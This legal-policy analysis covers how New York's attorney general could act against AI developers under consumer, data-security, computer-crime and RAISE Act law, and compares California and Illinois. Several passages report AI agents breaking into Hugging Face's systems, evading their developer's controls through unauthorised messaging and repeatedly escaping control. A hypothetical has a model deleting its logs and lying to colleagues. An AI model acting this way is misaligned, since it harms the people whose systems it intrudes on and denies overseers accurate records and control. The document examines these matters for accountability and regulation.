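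The limit to consumer-oriented conduct matters because AI developers sell so much to other companies. A false claim about testing is consumer-oriented if it appears on a public product page, but probably not if it appears in a contract negotiated with one bank. In that case, James would have to rely on section 63(12), which the office has used against businesses with little or no consumer contact.

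Before suing under section 349, the office must normally send the company a letter and give it ten calendar days to explain why the state should not sue. James can skip the letter if she wants an urgent court order and finds that a warning would not be in the public interest. A company has a complete defence if its conduct is subject to federal rules and complies with them. Weak federal rules on testing AI models could therefore weaken New York's consumer law.

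A judge can order the company to stop the practice and repay customers. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each violation, according to the New York State Senate's *Civil penalty* (2023), so the maximum total depends on how the judge counts violations. If a false web page misled 100,000 New Yorkers, the maximum would be $500 million if each person counted as a separate violation, but $5,000 if the page counted as one. Customers can also sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones.

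### Private data

Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 899-BB*, a business that breaks the SHIELD Act's rule on reasonable safeguards automatically violates section 349, and the attorney general can seek an injunction and the same $5,000 penalties. She can act before a breach, but the state has to show that the safeguards were unreasonable for a company of that kind.

The SHIELD Act defines "private information" narrowly. IRMI's *The New York SHIELD Act Reasonable Security Requirement* lists biometric data used to identify people, and an email address or username combined with the account's password. A conversation with a chatbot about a failing marriage may be far more sensitive than a password, but it usually isn't private information under the act. If a developer promised to keep such conversations secure and did not, the attorney general's better claim would be deception.

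A second set of duties applies after a data breach. The business that owns or licenses the data must tell affected New Yorkers within 30 days of discovering the breach, according to FindLaw. Notice is not required if the business's own authorised staff exposed the data by accident and the business reasonably concludes that harm is unlikely. If it breaks the notice rule knowingly or recklessly, a court can fine it up to $20 per missed notice, up to a maximum of $250,000, according to ProteusCyber's copy of the act. That is a small sum for a large AI company, which might worry more about the publicity of a lawsuit and an order to change its security.

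### The federal hacking law

State officials say they can also bring civil cases over violations of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices*. The act is mainly a criminal law, and federal prosecutors bring the criminal cases, but anyone who suffers enough damage or loss from a violation can also sue the person responsible. The state might therefore be able to sue as a victim if an AI agent broke into a state agency's computers.

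When the victim is somebody else, James's obvious alternative is section 63(12), New York's business fraud law. A New York court held in *People v. Anderson*, also excerpted by vLex, that illegality under that section can mean a violation of "State, municipal, or Federal law". On this reading, a developer that repeatedly violates the federal hacking act also violates section 63(12), and James can ask a state judge to stop it.

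Congress attached conditions to victims' right to sue under the hacking act, and a developer could reasonably argue that a state should not get around them by bringing a federal claim under New York law. It might also try to move the case to federal court. James could avoid both arguments by relying on New York's own computer crimes instead. The state's Penal Law forbids a person to knowingly use a computer without authorisation, or to cause someone or something else to use it, which fits AI agents rather well. Under either law, she would have to prove what the company knew or intended, because a civil case based on a crime must establish every element of that crime.

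### The Hugging Face break-in

Hugging Face has long had its headquarters in New York City, so James has more reason than most attorneys general to take an interest in what happened there. In July 2026, hundreds of agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked the company's systems for about two and a half days, according to *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, a lawsuit the California Attorney General's Office later filed.

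James's simplest claim would concern what OpenAI told people before the attack. According to California, the company assured the public that it ran such tests under strict control and constant oversight. If those assurances were false and reached New York customers, section 63(12) and section 349 could apply, and nobody would have to decide what the agents were trying to do.

A case over the break-in itself is harder to make. The federal hacking act generally requires intentional access, and an AI agent can't be a defendant, so the state would have to prove that OpenAI, through its staff, intended the access. California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", which may well be true, but that wouldn't by itself prove intent.

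The state could argue that an AI agent is like an employee. A company often has to answer for what its employees do deliberately in the course of their work, and agents increasingly do the work of employees. But the law treats an employee as a person with a mind of her own, and it has never treated software that way. A judge who accepted the analogy would in effect hold developers criminally responsible whenever their agents did something harmful on purpose. A trial judge seems more likely to leave such a large step to the Legislature.

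A more conventional argument depends on what OpenAI's staff knew. If they realised that agents were getting into other people's systems and left them running, it becomes easier to argue that the company knowingly caused the later intrusions. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs of trouble in the weeks before the attack. Missing the signs would only be careless, but ignoring them would mean staff had understood them, and that difference could decide a hacking claim. OpenAI says its leaders did not understand the signs. A whistleblower who could say who understood the danger, and when, would greatly help the state.

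James could avoid the question of intent by calling the testing itself an unfair practice. A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in 2015, under the federal law on which New York modelled its definition. It let regulators pursue the hotel group Wyndham for unfairness because its poor security had allowed hackers to steal guests' card details, although Wyndham had plainly not wanted them to. This argument is weaker in New York because the state's law requires the conduct to be consumer-oriented. Unlike Wyndham's guests, Hugging Face is a business, and it was not acting as OpenAI's customer when the agents attacked it. The sentence that lawmakers deleted in March would have counted injuries to businesses, which closely fits this case. Without it, James would need to show that the testing also injured consumers, perhaps people whose data or work was on the platform.

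Under the SHIELD Act, if the agents reached New Yorkers' private information on Hugging Face's servers, Hugging Face would have to notify them, even though it was the victim, because it held the data. OpenAI would have that duty only for its own data. California alleges that agents also gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If those systems held users' private information, a lawyer could still dispute whether a breach had occurred, because the notice rule refers to access by "a person without valid authorization" and the agents are software. A court would probably reject that argument, because the purpose of the rule is to warn people that their information has escaped.

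Finally, James could allege a public nuisance, an old legal claim against conduct that endangers the public or interferes with rights that everyone shares. The claim doesn't always require intent, but it has had mixed results in New York. In 2021 the state and two counties persuaded a jury that the drug maker Teva had contributed to a public nuisance through its opioids. But in 2003 a state appeals court dismissed a nuisance suit against gun manufacturers, partly because it worried about how far such claims could extend, and OpenAI would no doubt cite that ruling.

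All these claims need a link to New York. Under the FAIR Act, the attorney general can sue a company based elsewhere if it does business in the state, and a New York company over business it does elsewhere. Cubita and Turetsky write that the act only "purportedly" gives her this reach, and the federal Constitution still requires a connection between the company, the state and the claim. OpenAI sells to New Yorkers and its agents attacked a company headquartered in New York City, so the connection looks strong even if the servers were somewhere else. If the agents had broken into an Ohio firm with no New York customers, James might have had little basis for a claim other than OpenAI's statements to New Yorkers.

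### California's suit against OpenAI

*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the break-in. He sued OpenAI on November 16. Florida had already sued the company in June over harm to consumers from its finished product, but California's case is about how OpenAI builds and tests its models, which is also the subject of James's alert.

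In the suit, Bonta claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public and by testing models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards. He also claims that its testing is a public nuisance. His case therefore doesn't depend on showing that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack. He blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, describes the break-in as one of many failures, and says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

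That number would also help New York answer any argument that the Hugging Face attack was a single event and so not "repeated". But a loss of control is not necessarily a crime, or even a danger to anyone outside the company, so the state would need to know what happened in each case.

California says it still lacks information it sought from OpenAI. According to the complaint, the company answered the state's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. An office with full legal power to demand records can still spend months arguing over what a company must hand over. A tip about a specific incident could make the next subpoena much harder to evade.

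Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the conduct, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He also asks for restitution and a penalty of $2,500 per violation against each defendant, according to *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026). If a court counted only 80 losses of control, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, which is trivial for OpenAI, but it could be far larger if the court counted misled users instead. An order letting a judge supervise how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than a penalty of either size.

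OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem since July. It had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the organisations affected, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. He said OpenAI took misalignment seriously and would keep engaging constructively with Bonta's office.

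The point about other labs is somewhat persuasive, since Anthropic's models also broke into real companies during tests. But it supports suing more companies better than it supports dropping this case, and it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions. The two sides also give incompatible accounts of how far OpenAI cooperated, which the judge can check against what the company produced.

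A win for Bonta would show James which evidence persuades a court, though it would not bind a New York judge. Her office could seek twice as much per violation under section 349 as Bonta could under California's unfair competition law. But the California law is easier to use against a developer because it doesn't require repeated illegal acts or confine the state to consumer-oriented conduct.

### Dangerous development that breaks no law

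Some of the conduct that worries AI workers most would not violate any of these laws. For example, if a manager cancels a test for biological weapons risks that the company never promised to run and no statute requires, James would have no fraud or illegality to allege in court.

The attorney general's best chance would be to call the cancellation unfair, since section 349 covers practices "likely" to cause substantial injury. If the model were unreleased, she would have to explain which consumers it was likely to injure. Even after release, a court might not consider a 1% chance of a disaster likely, however severe the disaster. The judge would also have to weigh the danger against the model's benefits, which courts are poorly equipped to do for a technology whose own developers disagree about it.

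Deception law also gives companies an incentive not to publish detailed safety commitments, because the state can enforce those commitments and it is much harder to prove that a developer lied if it promised nothing. The RAISE Act will weaken this incentive in January, when large developers must publish safety frameworks and James can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

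Under section 63(8) of the Executive Law, the attorney general can investigate matters of public safety without suspecting a crime, if the governor approves. Her office used this section in 2021 to investigate harassment allegations against Governor Andrew Cuomo, after his own office referred the matter. A witness who ignores a subpoena without reasonable cause commits a misdemeanour, and so does an investigator who reveals a witness's name without permission from the governor or the attorney general. An AI worker who answered questions in such an inquiry would have a good claim to protection under Section 740, even if she had not warned her employer first.

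James has announced no inquiry of this kind into AI, and she would need Hochul's approval to open one. Under section 63(8), she could establish what a company had done and publish her findings, but she could not order the company to stop. Legislators would have to decide whether to outlaw the conduct.

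## What the RAISE Act adds from January 2027

From January 1, 2027, the RAISE Act will give James a law written specifically for AI developers. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, follow what they publish, and report the most serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It does not ban building or releasing a dangerous model.

The bill that lawmakers passed in June 2025 barred large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as 100 deaths, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. Governor Hochul complained in a memo that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed it in December 2025 on the condition that lawmakers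 rewrite it, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and the March 2026 rewrite dropped the ban and took most of its wording from California's SB 53. It also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

### Which developers and which dangers

The act's *Section 1420* (New York State Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Ten thousand chips, each doing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to do that many. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer can pass the threshold by continuing to train an older model.

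A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun training such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with companies under common control with it, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A bank that builds a chatbot on someone else's model is not a frontier developer. Money from investors isn't revenue, so a laboratory that sold nothing could raise billions and train a model as capable as any other without counting as large.

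According to Morrison Foerster, catastrophic risk has the same meaning as in SB 53. It is the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime unsupervised, or evades human control. Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in the value of a company's shares.

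Developers have to report only "critical safety incidents". The definition is close to SB 53's, but theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or physical injury, not just loss of property. As in California, the term also covers a loss of control that kills or injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and some cases where a model deceives its developer outside a test designed to provoke deception.

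Under this definition, a developer might not have to report another attack like the one on Hugging Face. Nobody has reported an injury from that attack, or damage anywhere near $1 billion, so only the clause on deception could apply. The agents got around OpenAI's controls by exchanging messages it had not allowed, and the test was designed to measure hacking rather than deception. James could argue that the clause therefore applies, but OpenAI could answer that communicating in secret is different from deceiving the developer. California says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times, and most of those episodes would presumably go unreported under this definition.

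The clause on harm from a catastrophic risk is also unclear. Suppose a model attacks a hospital network in a way that could have killed 200 people, but kills nobody and costs the hospital $2 million. The state could call this harm from a catastrophic risk. The developer could reply that such a risk hasn't materialised until the catastrophe happens. DIGIT, the office in the Department of Financial Services that will administer the act, could use its rulemaking power to clarify the clause.

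The act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. That includes a chatbot on sale there, but it may not include a research model that never leaves a company's servers in California, unless some of the people developing it work in New York. This could be a serious gap. As Narayan (2026) points out in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model. James could argue that the model was operating in New York when it broke into a company based there, but a court might read "operating" as referring to where the developer ran it.

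### What developers have to do

The full text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, gives every frontier developer a few duties and large ones many more.

| Duty | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency report when releasing a new or substantially modified model | Basic facts, such as the release date, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company | Also summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
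| Safety framework | None | Publish it, follow it and review it every year |
| Truthful statements | About catastrophic risk and how the company manages it | Also about whether it follows its framework |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Risks from internal use of models | None | Send DIGIT a summary of any assessment every three months, unless they agree on another schedule |
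| Registration | None | File ownership and contact details, renew them every two years and pay a share of DIGIT's costs |

Large developers must register by January 1 through a portal that DIGIT opened on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The framework matters most to a law enforcement office because it turns a company's own promises into duties. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, how it reviews its precautions before release, how it protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff, and what it does about models that evade oversight inside the company. The act doesn't dictate what a company must promise on each topic. A developer could promise to stop training any model that passed a certain test of weapons knowledge, or only to review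 the result and take "appropriate" precautions. James would have much more trouble showing that a developer had broken the second promise.

A developer can change its framework but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It can also redact trade secrets and details that would endanger security if published, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

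### When the 72 hours begin

The time limit starts when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore can't necessarily extend its deadline by putting off an official decision.

Suppose a large developer's staff use a new model to write code. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an engineer notices gaps in the logs that record the model's actions. At 3 p.m. on Tuesday she confirms that the model deleted the entries and gave her colleagues a false explanation. She already knows from the company's tests that the model can carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. A committee meets at 11 a.m. on Friday and concludes that this was a critical safety incident.

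The engineer probably had enough facts for a reasonable belief on Tuesday afternoon, which would make the report due at 3 p.m. on Friday, four hours after the committee meets. If the deadline ran from the committee's decision instead, the company would have until 11 a.m. on Monday, March 8. The company could argue that it may choose the later starting point because the act joins the two with "or". A court would be unlikely to accept this, because a company could then put off its report indefinitely by never holding the meeting.

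A stronger argument for the company is that the engineer knew on Tuesday, but "the developer" did not. The act doesn't specify whose knowledge counts. Courts usually treat what employees learn on the job as known to the company, but a developer might persuade a judge that one engineer's suspicion is not yet the company's belief. The events at OpenAI over the summer would have been a hard case, because an internal team saw the warning signs weeks before the company's leaders understood them.

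If the engineer discovers at 9 a.m. on Wednesday that the model is interfering with hospital equipment, the company has until 9 a.m. on Thursday to tell a suitable authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

The report to DIGIT can be very short. It must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. The company can amend the report later, so it has little excuse for waiting until its investigation is complete.

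### Who can sue, and for how much

Only the attorney general can sue for the act's main penalties, and she can seek them only from large frontier developers. She can sue if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement that the act forbids, fails to report an incident or fails to follow its own framework. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the fines among the provisions that apply to all frontier developers, but the act's section on violations mentions only large ones.

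Smaller frontier developers therefore have duties that carry no penalty. James might still be able to act against one that repeatedly broke the law, because section 63(12) of the Executive Law covers almost any kind of repeated illegality. The developer would argue that legislators had deliberately exempted it from penalties.

Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If James proved that a developer had hidden an incident, broken its framework and then lied about following it, a court could impose at most $7 million. That is 1.4% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, about the smallest that could face these penalties, and 0.014% for one with $50 billion. Under the version of the act that lawmakers passed in June 2025, the same three violations could have cost $70 million.

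Even the $7 million figure holds only if a judge treats the second and third violations as "subsequent". If James sued a developer over all three at once, the developer might argue that none was subsequent because no court had yet found a first violation, and that the maximum was therefore $3 million. The act also doesn't specify whether failing to report an incident for a month is one violation or thirty. It lets DIGIT charge $1,000 a day for failure to register but has no similar provision for the penalties James can seek, so a judge would probably count the month as one violation.

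The act's one outright ban on operating a frontier model in New York applies to large developers that haven't registered. A company that ignored the ban for a whole year would owe only $365,000 in daily fines, plus its unpaid share of DIGIT's costs. James might be able to seek a larger penalty by arguing that the registration form is also a document the company failed to "transmit".

The Attorney General can combine the act with older laws, because its duties add to existing ones. This could matter more than the act's own penalties, since its section on violations provides only for money, whereas under section 63(12) a judge can order a company to change what it does. If a false statement about a framework also misled a large number of consumers, the $5,000 penalties under section 349 of the General Business Law could add up to far more than $7 million.

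### What an insider can reveal that filings cannot

Without insiders, the state will mostly know what developers decide to tell it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes the approach New York has adopted from California, in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives officials some means of checking. The report argues that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York has the same problem, and workers could do some of the checking.

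A company's filings won't show an incident that it hides. Even a worker who saw the incident may not be able to find out whether her employer reported it, because reports to DIGIT are exempt from the state's public records law, and the annual summaries that DIGIT must produce from 2028 will be anonymised. The engineer with the deleted logs doesn't need to know this, because if she tells James what the model did and when the company found out, the state's lawyers can ask DIGIT whether it has a matching report.

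She could also report the incident to DIGIT herself, since the act requires it to accept reports from the public. But DIGIT must review reports from developers and only "may" review others, so a worker who wants an enforcement lawyer to read her account has good reason to use James's portal as well.

Insiders can also show that a company has not followed its framework. If a manager cancels a biological weapons test that the framework promised, the company's transparency report might leave the test out, and an outside reader could assume that another test had replaced it. The manager's message cancelling the test would show whether that was true. An engineer who reported the cancellation would also have firmer protection under Section 740, because she would be reporting a breach of law.

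The company might claim that it had already dropped the test from its framework and still had time left in the 30 days allowed for publishing the change. Someone who attended the meetings could say whether the company made that decision before the cancellation or invented the explanation afterwards.

Proof of what executives knew is particularly useful in a case about a false statement, because the RAISE Act excuses a statement that a developer made in good faith if it was reasonable in the circumstances. The act is harder to enforce in this respect than section 63(12), under which an honest mistake can count as fraud. A test record may prove that a company's claim was wrong, and an email that warned an executive a week before she made the claim would be strong evidence that the excuse does not apply.

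### Conduct before January 2027

James almost certainly can't use the act to punish what a developer did in 2026. It has no clause covering earlier conduct, and New York courts presume that a new law applies only to the future unless the legislature clearly said otherwise. Judges sometimes make exceptions for laws that improve an existing remedy, as one appeals court did with the new wording of Section 740, but they are much less likely to do so for a law that creates new duties and penalties of up to $3 million.

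It is less clear how the act treats incidents that happen in 2026 but are discovered in 2027. In July 2026 Anthropic found intrusions that had begun in April, and a developer could easily make a similar discovery in January. If it learns on January 12, 2027 that one of its models caused a critical safety incident in November, it could argue that the act doesn't cover November. James seems to have the better argument, because the duty is to report "any" such incident within 72 hours of learning about it, and she would be punishing the company's silence in 2027 rather than the incident itself. If the company had known everything in November, its 72 hours would have ended before the duty existed, and it probably would never have to report.

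False statements raise a similar problem. A developer that made a misleading claim about its safety tests in 2026 and left it online might argue that it has not "made" a statement since the act took effect. It would lose that defence if it repeated the claim in its framework or in a new model's transparency report.

A worker who has evidence from 2026 has no reason to wait for January. New York's older laws against deception already apply, and SB 53 has imposed duties similar to the RAISE Act's in California since the start of 2026. The evidence may also help prove a later violation. For example, an October 2026 memo warning that a monitoring system didn't work would be very damaging to a company that praised the system in February 2027.

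### California and Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third state law, SB 315, in early July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as substantially modelled on the other two. All three use the same computing-power and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

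| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration or ownership statement | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Whistleblower provisions of its own | Yes | No | Yes |
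| Maximum for three violations | $3 million | $7 million | $7 million |

New York thus has the shorter deadline but lacks the audit and whistleblower provisions. An auditor can request test records that an engineer might otherwise have to copy, so a state that requires audits relies less on employees willing to risk their jobs. James may still benefit from the Illinois law, which has rules on publishing audit reports. If an auditor found that a company hadn't followed its framework, she would have an excellent reason to question the same company in New York.

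The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank that usually argues for lighter regulation, published its own comparison, *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), in October. In it, John Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point, because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. An earlier AEI article, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, had criticised a draft of the RAISE Act that included audits and mandatory testing procedures.

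More states may follow. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, and mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

### Is the act too weak?

Critics can point out that lawmakers removed the bill's ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, as well as its audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says the audits disappeared after months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. The remaining provisions let each developer choose the standards by which the state will judge it.

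The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* objects to mandatory audits on the grounds that, without a clear and trusted method of evaluation, auditors would produce inconsistent and even meaningless results. This objection is persuasive for audits of whether a model is safe, but much less so for audits of whether a company ran the tests it promised, which mostly require checking records.

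The threshold of 10^26 operations creates another gap. A developer can use a large model's output to train a smaller one with similar abilities, a technique called knowledge distillation. The 2025 bill defined this technique, as Hunton shows, but the final act doesn't mention it. A distilled model that needed less computing power could therefore fall outside the act despite being nearly as dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged a related problem when they wrote that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risks in future (their findings are reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53*, 2025). The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns of the trade-off between missing dangerous models and setting a much lower threshold that would cover many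 harmless ones.

The act may also be unenforceable against some foreign companies. John Eden of the law firm Burgher Gray argued in January 2026 that the attorney general has no practical way to obtain records or collect a penalty from a Chinese developer with no presence in the United States, even if New Yorkers can use its model. He is probably right, but many state laws have this weakness, and it is a poor reason to exempt the companies that James can reach.

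The Act's most serious weakness is probably its narrow definition of a critical safety incident. AI agents attacked a New York company months before the Act's effective date, and the Act might not have required anyone to report the attack even if it had been in force. If so, it would miss much of what the state most needs to learn about. DIGIT can consider additional reporting requirements through rulemaking, so it could fix some of this without waiting for the Legislature. Until it does, workers may be the only source of information about near misses.

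### Is it too burdensome?

The most common complaint is about the number of states involved. The Center for American Entrepreneurship warns of 50 inconsistent sets of rules, and quotes Daniel Didech, the lead sponsor of the Illinois bill in the state's House, as saying, "The states shouldn’t be doing this." Didech may well be right that a federal approach would be best, but his preference isn't evidence that the state laws conflict. In response to the same worry, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) said that New York had chosen to harmonise its law with California's. OpenAI has endorsed the shared model as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Where deadlines for reporting incidents differ, a company that can report within 72 hours can also meet a 15-day deadline.

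The R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* warns that transparency reports under SB 53 could expose trade secrets or vulnerabilities and be expensive to prepare. New York's act lets developers redact this sensitive information, requires summaries rather than full test results, and allows developers to use the "system cards" that many already publish with their models. Redaction may be the bigger problem for the state, since a developer could black out the part that shows it skipped a test.

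AEI's earlier article made a more basic objection, that the real danger of AI-assisted weapons is how easily people can get dangerous materials. Controlling those materials is surely worthwhile, but it wouldn't stop a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, both of which the act also covers.

The cost of DIGIT itself is harder to judge. Large developers must each pay a proportional share of the office's costs, and so few companies qualify that each could owe a noticeable amount, though surely a small one compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

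## New York's AI oversight offices and the federal challenge to state laws

Those fees will fund the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which will rely mostly on what companies choose to tell it. DIGIT will receive developers' registrations, incident reports and quarterly risk summaries, while insiders' complaints go through the portal to Attorney General James. DIGIT is part of the Department of Financial Services, whose head is appointed by the governor, whereas the attorney general is elected. The state may therefore hold a company's and a worker's accounts of the same incident in two offices with different leaders.

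### What DIGIT collects

Large developers must register so the state knows who owns them and whom to call. Under the New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, a privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who held such a stake in the past five years. A developer with a publicly traded parent must name only owners of 50% or more, so Google will probably have much less to disclose than OpenAI. A developer must renew its statement early if ownership of a model changes or the statement's details change materially.

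DIGIT must publish a list of registered companies. The law excludes their contact details from the list but doesn't specify whether their ownership details should be included.

The law also requires large developers to pay "pro rata" shares of DIGIT's costs but doesn't specify the basis for dividing them. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten companies registered, equal shares would be $500,000 each, while a split by revenue would charge the biggest companies many times what the smallest paid. Either method gives DIGIT dedicated funding, which many state AI officials lack. In a November survey of state technology chiefs, 56% of respondents had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026).

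DIGIT has little power to punish companies. It must give notice and hold a hearing before it can impose the $1,000 daily fine or recover unpaid fees. The fine also applies to a company that does not correct false information in its form. Only Attorney General James can seek penalties against a company that hides an incident or violates its safety framework.

### Who gets to read the reports

Almost nobody outside government will see an incident report. The public-records exemption in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) seems to cover reports from members of the public as well as companies. That helps a worker who reports an incident to DIGIT, because her employer can't use a records request to get a copy.

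The exemption for companies' quarterly summaries appears to contain a drafting mistake. It refers to assessments of internal use "pursuant to section fourteen hundred twenty-one", but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A journalist could argue that the summaries are therefore open to the public. A judge would probably reject that argument, since the same law requires DIGIT to restrict even its own staff's access to them.

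The state has a reasonable case for secrecy. A report on how a model got past its developer's controls could help someone else's model do the same, and companies may write more frankly if competitors and reporters can't read the reports. Aviation practice partly supports this. Since the 1970s, pilots have reported near misses confidentially to a NASA-run system, which removes identifying details before publishing. But when a plane crashes, federal investigators publish a detailed account that names the airline. New York's RAISE Act makes no such distinction. Even if a company reported a loss of control that killed someone, the act would not require the state to tell the public which model was involved.

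The annual summaries that begin in 2028 will only partly make up for this. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) describes them as public, but the statute only requires DIGIT to send them to the governor and certain legislators. With that many political readers, they are unlikely to stay private. A bigger problem is that few companies qualify as large developers. With perhaps a dozen filing, DIGIT may have to leave out many details to keep an incident anonymous.

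### Whether the two offices must share what they learn

DIGIT "may" send incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and it "shall consider" sending them to the attorney general, but it can decide not to. In making that decision, its staff may weigh the risk to a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The RAISE Act does not require James to pass complaints to DIGIT.

This could let a late report go unnoticed. Suppose the engineer confirms on Tuesday, March 2, that a model deleted its logs and lied about it. Her company files its report the following Monday and writes that it learned of the problem on Friday. The report would look on time to DIGIT. James would have the engineer's complaint, which gives the date as Tuesday, but not the company's report. Either office could miss a violation that would be obvious to anyone who compared the two documents.

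DIGIT would have little reason to refuse if James asked for the report. James has better reasons to withhold complaints from DIGIT, because every additional reader makes it more likely that a whistleblower's name gets out, and DIGIT's staff will be in regular contact with the companies. The sensible arrangement would be for James's lawyers to check each complaint against DIGIT's files without handing it over. Coverage of the two offices mentions no such arrangement, though the offices could make one without new legislation.

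DIGIT can also share reports outside New York, because the phrase "other governmental entities" isn't limited to the state. This is riskier because the exemption applies only to New York's public records law, so an agency in California or Washington would have to rely on its own rules to keep a report confidential. Narayan suggests that states use an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel. DIGIT is well placed to try this because it is part of a financial regulator.

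### What New York did after the alert

On September 21, four days after the press reported the alert, Governor Hochul held a press conference in Manhattan with James and the RAISE Act's sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Hochul introduced Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had headed compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, as DIGIT's deputy director in charge of the act, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026).

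Gilman was also DIGIT's first full-time employee. Hochul had announced the office in her State of the State address at the start of the year, and it hired him a little over three months before the act takes effect. WRFA reports that financial-services staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already preparing for the law, and that more full-time staff would follow in the coming weeks and months. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, which gave companies about seven weeks to register.

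A week later, on November 17, James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET Unit. Cristy Phillips, previously special counsel in the attorney general's Economic Justice Division, leads it. The unit is part of that division and will work closely with the Bureau of Internet and Technology. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, draft policy proposals and give technical help to investigators elsewhere in the office. That help could matter a lot in assessing complaints that come in through the alert, since few lawyers can judge a complaint about a training run alone.

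James had not finished hiring for the unit when she announced it, and none of the reports gives its size or budget. According to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*, the unit covers data security, deceptive business practices, chatbots that don't disclose they aren't human, AI-generated intimate images, and advertisements that use AI in place of human performers.

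It also covers a law that Hochul signed in October to restrict unsafe chatbot features for children, which takes effect in June 2027. *Here's where key legislation stands with Gov. Kathy Hochul* (Lewis, 2026) lists it among the bills she had signed by early November. Workers may find this law easier to use than the RAISE Act, because an engineer who knows that a harmful feature is still reaching children can describe a specific practice and group of victims. Section 740's child-welfare exception may also let her report the feature without first notifying her manager.

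Because the unit covers so many issues, scam victims and parents will probably send the office far more complaints than the AI researchers the alert addressed will, and their cases are easier to understand and to win. If the unit stays small, a complicated tip from inside a laboratory could wait a long time.

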